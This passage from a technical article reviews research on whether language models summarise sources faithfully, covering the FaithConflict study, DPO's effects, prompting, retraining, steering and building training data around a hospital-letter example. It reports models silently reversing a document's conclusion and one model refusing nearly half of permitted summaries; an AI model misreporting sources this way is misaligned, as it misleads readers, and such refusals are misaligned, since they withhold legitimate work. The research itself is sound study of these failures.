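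The gap depended heavily on the subject. It averaged 30.7 points for safety-related documents (medical or scientific misinformation and social stereotypes) and 16.8 points for false statements about ordinary facts and mathematics. It was about zero for contested questions, such as whether the multiverse is a scientific hypothesis. Models seem to override a document only when training has given them a firm position on the subject.

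The models also failed in different ways. After DPO, Tulu-3 70B reported the opposite of the source in 46.9% of its summaries of opposing safety documents, with no sign that it had changed anything. Claude did this in 1.3% of cases and refused in 46.6%. A silent reversal both omits what the source said and contradicts it. Refusals are inconvenient, but readers can see them, whereas they won't notice a reversal unless they read the source.

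### Which part of training is responsible

For four models, Zahraei and colleagues could compare the checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards:

| Model | FaithGap after supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
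| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled during DPO in every case, and the final stage did little to reduce it. On safety documents, silent reversals by Tulu-3 70B rose from 6.2% to 46.9% during DPO. Hedging also rose slightly, from 2.3% to 4.9%, although Zahraei and colleagues write that DPO "trains away" the hedges that would have made the reversals visible.

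The table doesn't include pretrained models, so part of the gap after supervised fine-tuning may have existed before that stage. Zahraei and colleagues' separate analysis of OLMo-3 7B gives some indication of whether it did. They took summaries written by the final model and calculated how likely each earlier checkpoint was to write them. On safety documents, the pretrained model gave faithful summaries a higher probability than unfaithful ones more often than the final model did, and this tendency was weakest after DPO. On the other documents, DPO made little difference.

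To test whether safety training causes the gap, they trained their own models from Llama-3.1 8B on the public Tulu 3 data, with and without safety-related examples. Another model identified those examples by looking for refusals, warnings and similar behaviour in the answers. Repeating some of the remaining examples kept the amount of training the same. These are the resulting FaithGaps:

| Training | Safety | Facts and mathematics | Contested questions | All |
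|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, all data | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 9.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no safety data | 14.9 | 10.3 | −0.5 | 8.7 |
| Followed by DPO, all data | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 | 21.8 |
| Followed by DPO, no safety data | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

Removing the safety data reduced the final gap on safety documents by 7.5 points, but it also cut the model's average score on safety tests from 80.1 to 48.4. Zahraei and colleagues call safety supervision "a primary driver" of unfaithfulness on these documents. The experiment is good evidence that safety supervision contributes, but about four fifths of the gap remained without it. DPO added 11.5 points to the overall gap without the safety data and 12.1 with them, so most of DPO's effect must come from something else.

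They propose that the model generalises from DPO pairs in which faithful summaries of harmful or false claims are marked as the worse answer. They don't report how many such pairs the data contain. Instead, they used the released Tulu 3 reward model to score matched pairs of answers written from templates, one faithful and one unfaithful. It scored the faithful answer higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions, 78.6% of pairs on safety documents, and only 23.1% of pairs on false statements about ordinary facts, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth.

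These results fit the proposed explanation for ordinary facts but not for safety. According to the formula, training on a reward that favours faithful answers should make them more likely, yet safety documents had the largest gaps. Real model outputs gave a different result from the templates. Unfaithful answers had a higher average score on safety documents at all 18 points in DPO training that Zahraei and colleagues checked, and the difference was significant at 12 of them. Another comparison of real outputs found no significant difference. Unfaithful answers by real models are often fluent corrections, which the reward model may score highly for their quality.

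Zahraei and colleagues therefore don't claim that the reward model prefers unfaithful answers on safety topics. They also don't blame DPO itself, because another method might have learned the same thing from the same preferences. Separating the effect of the method from that of the preferences would require training matched models on identical data with different methods.

### Telling the models to be faithful

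Zahraei and colleagues also gave every checkpoint an explicit instruction to report only what the document states, to add no "knowledge, opinion, or judgment" about whether the claim is true, and to be strictly faithful. For fifteen of the checkpoints, they compared the results with those from the plain prompt. These are some of the results on opposing documents:

| Model | Faithful with the plain prompt (%) | With the instruction (%) | Change |
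|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 96.1 | +17.5 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 69.6 | 86.8 | +17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.2 | 97.0 | +13.8 |
| Tulu-3 70B, final | 65.2 | 78.5 | +13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7 | 75.5 | +8.8 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85.0 | 93.5 | +8.5 |
| Tulu-3 8B, final | 73.2 | 68.0 | −5.2 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86.7 | 80.1 | −6.6 |

The median gain over all fifteen was 8.8 points. The instruction was only a few words long, but it removed 82% of the unfaithful summaries by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Some of GPT-4o's remaining failures completely reversed the document's conclusion. When a document concluded that people with mental illness are inherently dangerous, GPT-4o reported that the research had found no evidence for this.

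Zahraei and colleagues count five models that the instruction made worse, but one didn't change and another lost only 0.3 points. The other three, Llama-3.1 8B (2.1 points) and the last two models in the table, dropped noticeably.

The researchers attribute Gemma-3 12B's drop to the instruction's ban on opinion and judgment. On documents containing social stereotypes, the model's share of faithful responses fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. With the plain prompt, it had often reported the claim and added a separate note of disagreement, which was an honest way to avoid seeming to endorse it. The ban also covered these notes, and they disappeared.

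That can't be the whole explanation, because leaving out the note should still leave a faithful summary. Gemma-3 12B wrote only about 60 such notes in the entire dataset with the plain prompt, but with the instruction it produced 74 fewer faithful summaries of the stereotype documents alone. Gemma-3 27B added notes to about a quarter of its summaries of opposing safety documents, yet its faithful share on the stereotype documents rose by 11 points with the instruction. The ban may well have hurt the smaller model, but it is unclear why that model then misreported the claims instead of reporting them plainly. A sensible next test would be an instruction that allows clearly separated notes.

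The instruction's effect on Claude also depended on the type of failure. It raised Claude's faithful share from 64.3% to 91.3% on mathematics, but only from 25.2% to 39.7% on stereotypes. On safety documents, Claude's main problem was refusing, which the instruction doesn't cover.

Other prompts didn't remove the gap either. Asking the models to reason step by step before summarising widened it for 17 of the 22 checkpoints. Zahraei and colleagues also changed the task, asking models to answer a question "based solely on" the document or to decide whether the document supported a claim. Across 19 open models, the average gap on safety documents was still 30.6 points for answering questions and 33.0 for judging claims.

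Tulu-3 70B comes closest to the worked example. Without a system prompt, the supervised checkpoint was faithful on 92.9% of the opposing documents, and the instruction raised this to 96.4%. After DPO, the model was faithful on 68.1% without the instruction and 76.4% with it. Even with the instruction, the DPO checkpoint was much less faithful than the supervised checkpoint without it.

FaithConflict's documents are unusually forceful, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary text. Zahraei and colleagues also tested seven models on 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. Between 37% and 46% of the one-sentence summaries were unfaithful, but only two of 4,592 responses were silent reversals. Most of the failures were hedges, such as changing "proves" to "claims". Phrases like "according to the document" also count as hedging under the judge's rules, although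 many readers would find them acceptable in a summary of a Reddit post, so the rates for these posts are probably too high for most purposes. The comparison between paired documents in FaithConflict is more reliable because the same rules apply to both.

### Retraining and steering

Zahraei and colleagues then went back to the supervised checkpoint of Tulu-3 8B and repeated only the DPO stage, with 1,119 new pairs in which a faithful summary of an opposing document was the preferred answer. This reduced the FaithGap from 21.6 points, for the released DPO checkpoint, to 10.7. (The 21.6 differs from the 26.1 in the table above because these tests had no system prompt.) Their data also allow a comparison with the instruction:

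| Version of Tulu-3 8B, without a system prompt | Faithful on opposing documents (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised checkpoint | 88.4 |
| Released DPO checkpoint | 74.1 |
| Released DPO checkpoint, with the instruction | 75.9 |
| DPO repeated with the new pairs | 86.7 |

Retraining improved this model by 12.6 points, while the instruction improved it by 1.8, which suggests the problem wasn't mainly a lack of clear directions. However, the supervised checkpoint was more faithful than the retrained model and had a smaller gap, at 6.3 points. On this measure, leaving out DPO would have worked better than repairing it. The new pairs also replaced the original preference data, so part of the improvement may come from leaving out the old pairs. Zahraei and colleagues note that they didn't test the retrained model's safety or general ability, so it is unknown whether retraining harmed either.

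A third option is to change the model's internal state while it writes. Each layer represents each token as a list of numbers, called *activations*. A *direction* is a pattern in those numbers, and *steering* strengthens or weakens that pattern without retraining the model.

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) fine-tuned models to answer from either the context or memory, as instructed. If the context places Paris in England, for example, a model should answer "England" when told to use the context and "France" when told to use its own knowledge. The paper found a single direction, in one layer of each model, that determined which source the model used. The same direction worked in the base and instruction-tuned versions without this fine-tuning. Models that did better on the task separated the two kinds of answer more clearly along this direction.

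This suggests that models may already have a usable switch between context and memory before anyone trains them to obey such an instruction. Retraining might then only need to connect the instruction to the switch more reliably. But the evidence comes from questions with one-word answers, so it may not apply to long summaries, which involve many separate choices about what to include.

Zahraei and colleagues found a similar direction in Gemma-3 27B by comparing its activations on opposing and confirming versions of the same documents. Steering along it raised the share of faithful outputs from 76% to 93% on 100 documents. In another test, they removed the pattern while the model summarised 30 safety documents, chosen because the two versions produced very different activations. Keyword matching showed that 11 of the 12 unfaithful summaries became faithful and one of the 18 faithful ones became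 unfaithful. When a language model scored a different subset, only four of six unfaithful summaries became faithful.

The direction seems to separate words for attributing a statement, such as "according", from words that signal contrast, such as "despite" and "unfortunately", so Zahraei and colleagues don't interpret it as a representation of faithfulness. Doubling the steering strength from its best setting made the effect collapse. The written instruction alone brought this model to 93.5% on the full set of opposing documents, so they haven't shown that steering works better than the instruction.

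### What prompts can and cannot express

Theorists have asked more generally whether some behaviours are out of reach of any prompt. Part of this work concerns *prefix tuning*, in which developers leave the model's weights unchanged and train a set of numbers to put in front of the input. A written instruction at the start of the prompt influences later text through the same attention mechanism, but the numbers that represent it must correspond to actual words. A learned prefix of the same length can do anything such an instruction can, so limits on prefixes also apply to instructions.

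In an attention layer, the model computes a weighted average of information from the available tokens. *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) writes the effect of a prefix as

$$\text{new output}=(1-\lambda)\times\text{attention to the input}+\lambda\times\text{attention to the prefix}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. Suppose one layer gives a weight of 0.8 to the sentence about ramipril and 0.2 to the sentence about kidney function. If a prefix takes half of the attention, the weights become 0.4 and 0.1. The ratio is still four to one. Within that layer, the prefix can add information and weaken the effect of the input, but it can't make the kidney sentence more important relative to the ramipril sentence. Retraining can, because it changes the weights that produce the ratio.

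Petrov and colleagues made this argument in 2023, according to *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), and concluded that a prefix can only bias the output of attention layers. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* disputes how much this limit matters, because prefixes changed attention patterns considerably in its experiments. The two findings can both be true, since a prefix changes the output of the first layer, and the next layer then works from different input and may weight the letter's sentences differently. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* still found that prefix tuning performed badly, but attributes this to other causes. It also predicts that a prefix will have less effect when it is short relative to the input, as a one-line instruction before a long document would be.

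Other results depend on the model. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that no learned prompt can make a fixed single-layer model reproduce certain sets of just two examples, although fine-tuning can. Other proofs show that prompts can be extremely powerful, even able to make a model carry out any computation, but they use models built for the purpose. Neither kind of proof shows what a prompt can do with a particular commercial model.

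Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that, for some sets of questions, every model has some set of answers that no ordinary-token prompt of reasonable length can produce. This is plausible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different 100-token prompts, but there are about $10^{602}$ ways to answer 2,000 yes-or-no questions. So some of those sets of answers must have no 100-token prompt that produces them.

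That limit applies to arbitrary lists of answers, whereas "report only what the letter contains" is a single rule that current models can already follow much of the time. Yu and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, a prompt much longer than the task makes the model give the same answer to all questions that have the same length and last token. Developers regularly use long system prompts with short questions and don't see this happen, so the result probably applies to few practical cases.

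A Bayesian account fits the problem better. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a trained model as a predictor that begins with expectations from its training data and updates them on the prompt. In log-odds form, Bayes' rule is

$$\text{log-odds after the prompt}=\text{log-odds before it}+\text{strength of the evidence in the prompt}$$

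This has the same structure as the ramipril example, in which the instruction provided evidence worth 3 against a default of 4. A prompt can select and combine behaviours that the training data made possible, but adding any other behaviour requires changing the weights. Current models can clearly summarise faithfully, so the practical limit is more likely to be a strong default than a missing ability.

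### Poor prompt or trained default?

Many engineers would object that most of these failures come from poor prompts. Dingler (2026) argues in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* that developers often adjust a prompt until it works on a few inputs they can see, which he compares to fitting a model to its training data without testing it on other data. Such a prompt may fail on the next hundred inputs even though the model could do the task. The paper takes a position and reports no experiments of its own. Dingler also argues for repeated testing, citing a fall in GPT-4's accuracy on one fixed task from 84% to 51% between two versions in 2023. That fall also shows that the same prompt can get worse results after a model update.

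Zahraei and colleagues' data give this objection some support. One instruction removed most of the failures of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Zahraei and colleagues tried only one wording for summaries, and it had obvious weaknesses because it banned separate notes and didn't mention refusals. Better wording might have helped Claude and Gemma-3 12B considerably. Wording alone is a less plausible explanation for Tulu-3's results. With the same instruction, the 70B model was faithful on 96.4% of the opposing documents before DPO and on only 76.4% after it.

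A developer can test which explanation applies by comparing paraphrases, models and a retrained version on the same held-out cases. The first step is to write perhaps ten instructions that differ in substance as well as phrasing. Some should allow a separate note, some should mention refusals, and some should come after the document instead of before it. Several models should then answer every case with every instruction. Finally, the developer retrains one of the models on examples of the desired behaviour and tests it with the plain prompt. The pattern of failures indicates where to look:

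| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Different cases fail under different wordings, and one wording works well on held-out cases | The original prompt was poor |
| The same cases fail under every wording on one model, but other models handle them | That model has a strong default |
| The same cases fail under every wording, but not after retraining | A trained default was the main problem |
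| The same cases fail on every model, even after retraining | The source is ambiguous, the task is too hard or the scoring is wrong |

Suppose a model invents a reason for stopping a drug in 40 of 100 letters. If the ten wordings of the instruction produce between 6 and 38 such errors, the best one is worth adopting and improving. If they all produce between 30 and 36, and the same 27 letters fail every time, further rewording is unlikely to help much. If the retrained model then makes 5 errors with the plain prompt, the original model's default behavior was probably the main cause.

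Retraining can also help because the model learns the layout and length of the answers. To check for this, the developer can train a second copy on the same number of ordinary examples that don't target the problem. If the second copy improves just as much, the targeted examples didn't work by changing the default. The developer also needs to test both copies for coverage, refusals and general ability.

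With an open model, the developer can measure the log-odds directly by choosing two fixed answers, such as the two sentences about ramipril, and computing their probabilities with and without the instruction, before and after preference training. In the worked example, the instruction shifted the log-odds by 3 at both stages, and only the default changed. If the shift had fallen from 3 to 0.5, the model would have become less responsive to the instruction. The new training examples should then include the instruction, so that the model learns to follow it.

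Trying many wordings without success doesn't prove that no good one exists. Yu and colleagues show that even deciding whether a suitable prompt exists for a single question and answer is NP-complete, so no known efficient method works in every case. A developer has to stop searching at some point and should set the limit in advance, such as ten wordings or two days of work. Yu and colleagues also find that the number of cases needed to trust a tuned prompt grows roughly in proportion to its length, so a long prompt adjusted on thirty letters may not work on others.

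Developers who use a model through a company's interface often can't retrain it or see its probabilities, but they can compare paraphrases of the instruction and try other models. If every wording fails on the same cases and another model handles them, switching models is probably less work than rewording the prompt further. Otherwise, they can have a separate program or person check each claim against the source, which doesn't depend on the first model following the instruction.

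## Retraining on example answers

Developers who can retrain a model often start with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, or *references*. The training minimises the *cross-entropy loss*. For a reference with $n$ tokens, this is

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid i,d,q,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each token in the reference answer. The loss does not compare the answer with the document.

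Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on old discharge summaries. In 60% of those that mention a stopped drug, the doctor added "because" and a reason that isn't in the letter. If the model gives "because" a probability of $a$, its average loss on that token is

$$-0.6\log a-0.4\log(1-a)$$

The loss is smallest at $a=0.6$, where it equals 0.67. A model that gave a reason only 5% of the time would have a loss of 1.82, so training would push that rate back towards 60%. This assumes that nothing in the letters shows which summaries will give a reason. Likewise, if half of the doctors left out allergies, the model would learn to leave them out about half of the time.

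The doctors knew their reasons from treating the patients, but the model has only the letter. It learns to give a reason even when the letter doesn't include one, and will tend to supply one that was common in the training summaries. A model can therefore learn to add false information from reference summaries whose additions are all true.

### References that go beyond their sources

XSum, the collection of BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues studied in 2020, has this problem. Each of its 226,711 articles comes with a one-sentence summary, which is the introduction that the journalist wrote for the article. Details that appear only in the introduction are therefore missing from the source. Annotators checked the summaries of 500 articles by the journalists and by four models trained on XSum:

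| Share of summaries (%) | Journalists | Models |
|---|---|---|
| With any unsupported content | 76.9 | 73.1–79.3 |
| With material from outside the article | 73.1 | 63.3–71.5 |
| Misrepresenting something in the article | 7.4 | 16.9–19.9 |

The models added outside material almost as often as the journalists did, but what the models added was nearly always wrong. They also misrepresented the article more than twice as often as the journalists did, so imitation can't explain all of the models' errors.

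*FEQA* (2020) compared models trained on XSum with models trained on CNN/DailyMail, a news collection whose summaries stay closer to the wording of the articles. The models trained on CNN/DailyMail were much more faithful. Two models trained on XSum made faithfulness errors in more than half of their sentences. However, XSum also requires more rewriting, which could cause errors even if the articles fully supported every reference summary.

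A cleaner comparison keeps the task the same and changes only the example answers used in training. *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues, 2021) uses conversations in which one person answers another with the help of a Wikipedia passage. People also chat in such conversations, and an automatic classifier found that the passage entailed only 23% of the 73,571 training replies. The paper compares two copies of T5, an older Google model. One was trained on all of the replies, and the other on about 12,000 that were entailed by the passage, shared most of their words with it and avoided the first person. The passage entailed 45.1% of the first copy's replies and 91.9% of the second's. The second copy did much better with about a sixth of the data, though the true gain may be smaller because the same classifier helped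 choose the training replies and scored the results.

### Chat data and grounded data

Example answers can also shift a model's balance when they involve no documents. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023, in two stages. They first trained it to summarise news and answer questions from passages. They then trained it on 257,307 examples of general instructions and conversations, having removed any that came with a document.

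In the second stage, GPT-4's rating of how well the model followed general instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.74. Faithfulness, which an entailment model measured, fell from 0.82 to 0.55 on tasks that required the model to use its own words. It fell much less on questions that the model could answer by copying a phrase. The prompts for all of these tasks included the instruction "Do not include new information beyond the given passages," which the model followed less well after the second stage.

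Word overlap with a reference answer, the usual measure of quality, fell only from 0.34 to 0.32 on the own-words tasks, so the problem would not have been visible from that measure alone. One test article explained how to draw a spider web. After the first stage, the model's summary included two of the steps. After the second stage, the summary described the article as a great way to practise drawing and included none of the steps, so it had lost coverage as well as precision.

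Longer answers are an obvious possible cause of the drop in faithfulness, because the chat replies averaged 305 tokens and the grounded references averaged between 6 and 76. Wu and colleagues therefore looked separately at answers no longer than the reference and answers more than 100 tokens longer. Faithfulness fell substantially in both groups, though more in the long answers, so length explains only part of the drop.

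They also ran the experiment in reverse, starting from Vicuna-7B, a chat model made from LLaMA-7B. Training it on the grounded tasks reduced its instruction-following score by 37.9%, from 0.79 to 0.49. When asked for a sentence describing a baby duck, the original Vicuna wrote about a fluffy creature waddling around with its mother, while the retrained model wrote that it was a young duck without its full adult plumage. Length mattered here too, since in a separate sample the score fell by 36.8% overall but by 22.0% among answers whose length had hardly changed.

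### Mixing the data and selecting the best answers

Wu and colleagues call this a trade-off between following instructions and being faithful. Alternatively, each new stage of training may have made the model forget some of what it had learned in the previous one. To prevent this, the researchers trained Vicuna on both kinds of data at once. They also tried ReSet, which continues training a model on its own best answers.

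ReSet starts from the model trained on mixed data. For each of 8,000 training prompts, the model writes several answers with different sampling settings. Automatic judges score each answer by

$$\text{score}=\text{task performance}+2\times\text{faithfulness}$$

for grounded tasks, with instruction-following in place of faithfulness for general ones. Task performance is agreement with the reference. The model then trains on the best answer to each prompt. A variant, ReSet-S, samples twice as many answers per prompt but keeps only 2,000 examples. These are the results:

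| Training of Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness, own words | Faithfulness, copied answers | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Grounded data only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Mixed data | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| ReSet examples only | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Mixed data, then ReSet | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Mixed data, then ReSet-S | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

(For mixed data followed by ReSet, the paper prints 0.85 in the first column, but the three scores behind it average 0.88. Vicuna's initial 0.10 is partly due to its not using the expected answer format.)

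Mixing alone removed most of the conflict. The mixed model was 0.02 less faithful than the one trained only on grounded data and 0.04 worse at following instructions than the original Vicuna. Wu and colleagues describe mixing as far from ideal, but these losses are small compared with those from training in sequence. Forgetting therefore seems to explain most of the damage better than an unavoidable conflict between the two goals does.

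ReSet improved faithfulness further and kept instruction-following about the same. The result for ReSet-S suggests that a small set of carefully chosen answers can be more useful than a larger one, although ReSet-S differed from ReSet in its instruction-following judge and number of samples as well as its number of examples. On WikiSum, a collection of how-to articles that the models hadn't trained on, faithfulness also rose, from 0.80 with mixed data to 0.95 with either version of ReSet. But the faithfulness scorers that selected the training answers also graded the test, so part of the gain may come from the models learning to write answers that those scorers rate highly. None of the scores in the table measures coverage.

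### Evidence from newer models

There seems to be no direct replication of the two-stage experiment on recent models. The closest study is *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), which trained Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 29,000 examples. It trained one copy of each model to answer from the question alone, and another to give the same answers with a relevant passage placed before them and the loss computed only on the answer.

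When given a passage at test time, copies trained with passages had higher average accuracy over eleven datasets than copies trained without them, by 6.3 points for Llama 2, 3.8 for Llama 3.1 and 6.3 for Qwen. On a dataset built around conflicts between the passage and what the model had learned, the gains were 21.0, 11.6 and 12.8 points. Training on reference answers can therefore lead a model to use the source or to answer from memory, depending on whether the training examples include the source.

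When the training loss also covered the passage, the model tended to memorise the passage and became less grounded. Training with passages also made the models gradually forget some of the facts they knew, so the paper suggests switching to an ordinary model when there is no source. The paper also found that the ordinary copies attended more to their own earlier words, while the grounded copies attended more to the passage. Yang and colleagues had suspected that attention to a model's own words was the reason the later parts of long summaries were less well supported.

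Comparisons of pretrained models with their released chat versions give a mixed picture. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, put false statements into prompts, for example that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and recorded how often models followed them instead of their own knowledge:

| Model | One short false sentence: pretrained → chat (%) | Several coherent false sentences: pretrained → chat (%) |
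|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 → 26.3 | 98.3 → 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 → 22.0 | 100.0 → 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 → 36.9 | 99.7 → 99.2 |

The chat versions were much less likely to answer from a bare assertion in the prompt, but nearly as likely to answer from a developed passage. Most documents that people summarise are developed passages, so this change may matter little for summaries. Pandere and colleagues also found that mostly the same attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, controlled whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory in both versions. Training had changed how strongly those heads affected the answer without replacing them, which fits the earlier evidence of an existing switch between context and memory.

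*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) similarly found that pretrained models generally follow contradictory context at least as much as their chat versions do, with Qwen3-8B an exception. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), instruction tuning reduced the accuracy loss from added context by 40% to 70% but never eliminated it. These experiments test answers to single questions, and released chat models have usually gone through preference training as well, so the results don't show whether example answers alone would make a current model add unsupported details to a summary.

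### Teaching a model to obey a stated level

Filtering gives a model one fixed balance. A developer who wants an adjustable balance can instead keep all the references and label each with its own balance. In the hospital example, 60% of the summaries gave an unsupported reason. If each summary were tagged by whether it did, the model would minimize its loss by always giving a reason after one tag and never after the other. The developer can then choose the tag when using the model.

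Rashkin and colleagues added three tags to each example reply. The first recorded whether the reply avoided the first person, the second how many of its words came from the passage, and the third whether the passage entailed it. At test time, they always set the tags to the strictest values. The share of T5's replies that the passage entailed rose from 45.1% to 89.0%. The share of the passage's words that the replies repeated also rose, from 51.9% to 62.1%, so the replies didn't become more faithful by saying less about the passage. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's ratings for faithfulness rose from 3.66 to 4.64, but their ratings for relevance fell slightly, from 4.84 to 4.66. For example, when someone said that they had no sense of balance and found even a bicycle hard to ride, GPT-2 with the tags replied that people also use unicycles for something like mountain biking.

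*Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025) also uses unfaithful answers instead of discarding them. Teaching two Llama-2 models to distinguish faithful from unfaithful answers improved their faithfulness by about 12.8% and 12.6% on average.

### Removing the least certain facts

Users may want more than a strict setting and a loose one. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained Mistral-7B to write biographies that meet a requested percentage of correct facts. They built the training examples from the model's own answers:

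1. Mistral writes a biography without any requested level.
2. GPT-4 splits it into separate facts.
3. For each fact, Mistral answers whether it is true or false, and the probability of "True" becomes its confidence.
4. A program removes the least certain facts one at a time until the share that Wikipedia supports reaches the requested level.
5. GPT-4 joins the remaining facts into a paragraph, keeping the original wording where it can.

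Gong and colleagues repeated the removal for ten levels, from 10% to 100%. Suppose a biography has ten facts, of which seven are correct, and the false ones rank first, third and sixth from the bottom in confidence:

| Requested level | Facts removed | Facts left | Correct facts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 70% | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| 80% | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 90% or 100% | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The strictest version loses three correct facts because the model had less confidence in them than in the last error removed. If its confidence had perfectly separated correct facts from errors, this version would have kept all seven correct facts. The procedure also uses Wikipedia to decide when to stop removing facts, but the trained model has to answer without it. The model must learn roughly how cautious to be at each level and use its own confidence to choose which facts to leave out.

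The method produced 3,302 training examples from biographies of 450 people. At test time, the prompt asked the model to give only information that it was, say, 90% confident about. This table shows the percentage of biographies of new people that reached the requested level:

| Version of Mistral-7B | 80% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no level in the prompt | 15.9 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
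| Original, level in the prompt | 14.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned, level in the prompt | 18.7 | 12.6 | 23.6 |

Stating a level had no useful effect on the original model. After training, the average share of correct facts rose with the requested level, so the model had learned to use the number. But most of its biographies still missed the requested level at all three settings, and the gain at 80% was about five biographies out of the roughly 180 tested, which could easily be chance.

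Requests for 100% accuracy also produced biographies that were at least 90% correct more often than requests for 90% did. A biography with no errors meets every lower level too, so at least 23.6% of the biographies requested at 100% were at least 90% correct, compared with only 12.6% of those requested at 90%. The model seems to treat the number as a request to be more or less careful, without matching it to an actual error rate.

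Gong and colleagues also plotted the number of facts in an answer against the share that were correct. The fine-tuned model generally gave more facts than the original at the same level of correctness, though the researchers acknowledge that the gap isn't large. The difference was clearest at 100%, where the original model produced no fully correct biographies. The size of the advantage is hard to judge because the paper defines informativeness in two ways. The introduction defines it as correct facts relative to the length of the answer, and the methods section defines it as all facts, including false ones.

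The experiment covered only English biographies that one small model wrote from memory, checked against Wikipedia. To adapt the method to a hospital letter, a developer would check the claims against the letter instead and rank them by how strongly it supports them. The requested level would be a target for average precision, so it would be safer to build the examples by removing every claim below a fixed threshold. Developers can also use a reward to train a model on stated confidence thresholds, without writing an answer for each level.

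### Whether fine-tuning makes wording matter less

A model that obeys one phrase in training may not obey a paraphrase. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, always with the same instruction. Ten paraphrases of the task then served as test prompts. Choi defines *instruction sensitivity* as the standard deviation of the score across the paraphrases:

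| Model | Before training | After training with a short instruction | After training with a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Training reduced sensitivity by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models, whichever instruction it used. The 8B model was already fairly stable, and training with either instruction produced no statistically reliable change. However, the difference between the versions trained with the short and detailed instructions was reliable, and a third instruction, also longer than the short one, gave nearly the same result as the detailed one. Gemma-2-9B showed a similar difference that was not statistically reliable, and Mistral-7B showed none. The wording of the training instruction can matter for a model of this size, but it is hard to predict when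 it will.

The scoring method can also affect the result. On a shopping dataset, the 8B model's sensitivity rose after training from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171, depending on the training instruction, when the model wrote its answer freely. There was no such increase when the program instead compared the probabilities of the two possible answers.

Choi's models only had to choose between "Relevant" and "Irrelevant", so the effect on grounded writing is unknown. Low sensitivity isn't always good, because a model that ignored its instructions completely would have a sensitivity of zero. To control the balance, a model should respond the same way to "use only the letter" and "don't go beyond the letter", but differently to "add useful background". Training data therefore need to vary both the wording and the meaning of instructions.

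### Building a data set

The developer first chooses a target balance for each kind of request and collects sources that resemble those in real use. Existing answers can serve as references after someone has checked them for claims the source doesn't support and for relevant facts they leave out.

Repairing a faulty reference answer, by deleting unsupported claims and adding missing facts, is better than discarding it. Discarding every reference with an error favours short ones, as all-or-nothing marking does in FACTS Grounding, so the model would learn to say less.

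An automatic check will miss some errors. Suppose 20% of the claims in the example answers are unsupported, and the check accepts 30% of those and 95% of the supported ones. About 7% of the accepted claims will still be unsupported, so people should review a sample before training starts.

Some training examples should have sources that lack all or part of the answer. Wu and colleagues kept only questions whose answer appeared in at least one of the passages, so a model couldn't learn to decline from their question-answering data. An easy way to make an example with an incomplete source is to delete a sentence from the source and change the answer to match. Keeping the original example too teaches the model that the answer depends on the source, and prevents it from learning to decline whenever a question looks difficult.

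Here are four examples based on the hospital letter:

| Source | Request and instruction | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full letter | "When can she restart ramipril?" | "The letter gives no date. The ward stopped ramipril, her kidney function worsened during the stay, and she needs a kidney blood test within a week." |
| Letter without the sentence about the blood test | "When can she restart ramipril?" | "The letter gives no date. The ward stopped ramipril, and her kidney function worsened during the stay." |
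| Full letter | "What precautions should she take with doxycycline? Use only the letter." | "The letter gives no precautions for doxycycline." |
| Full letter | "What precautions should she take with doxycycline? Put general knowledge under its own heading." | "The letter gives no precautions for doxycycline. General knowledge: it makes skin burn more easily in the sun." |

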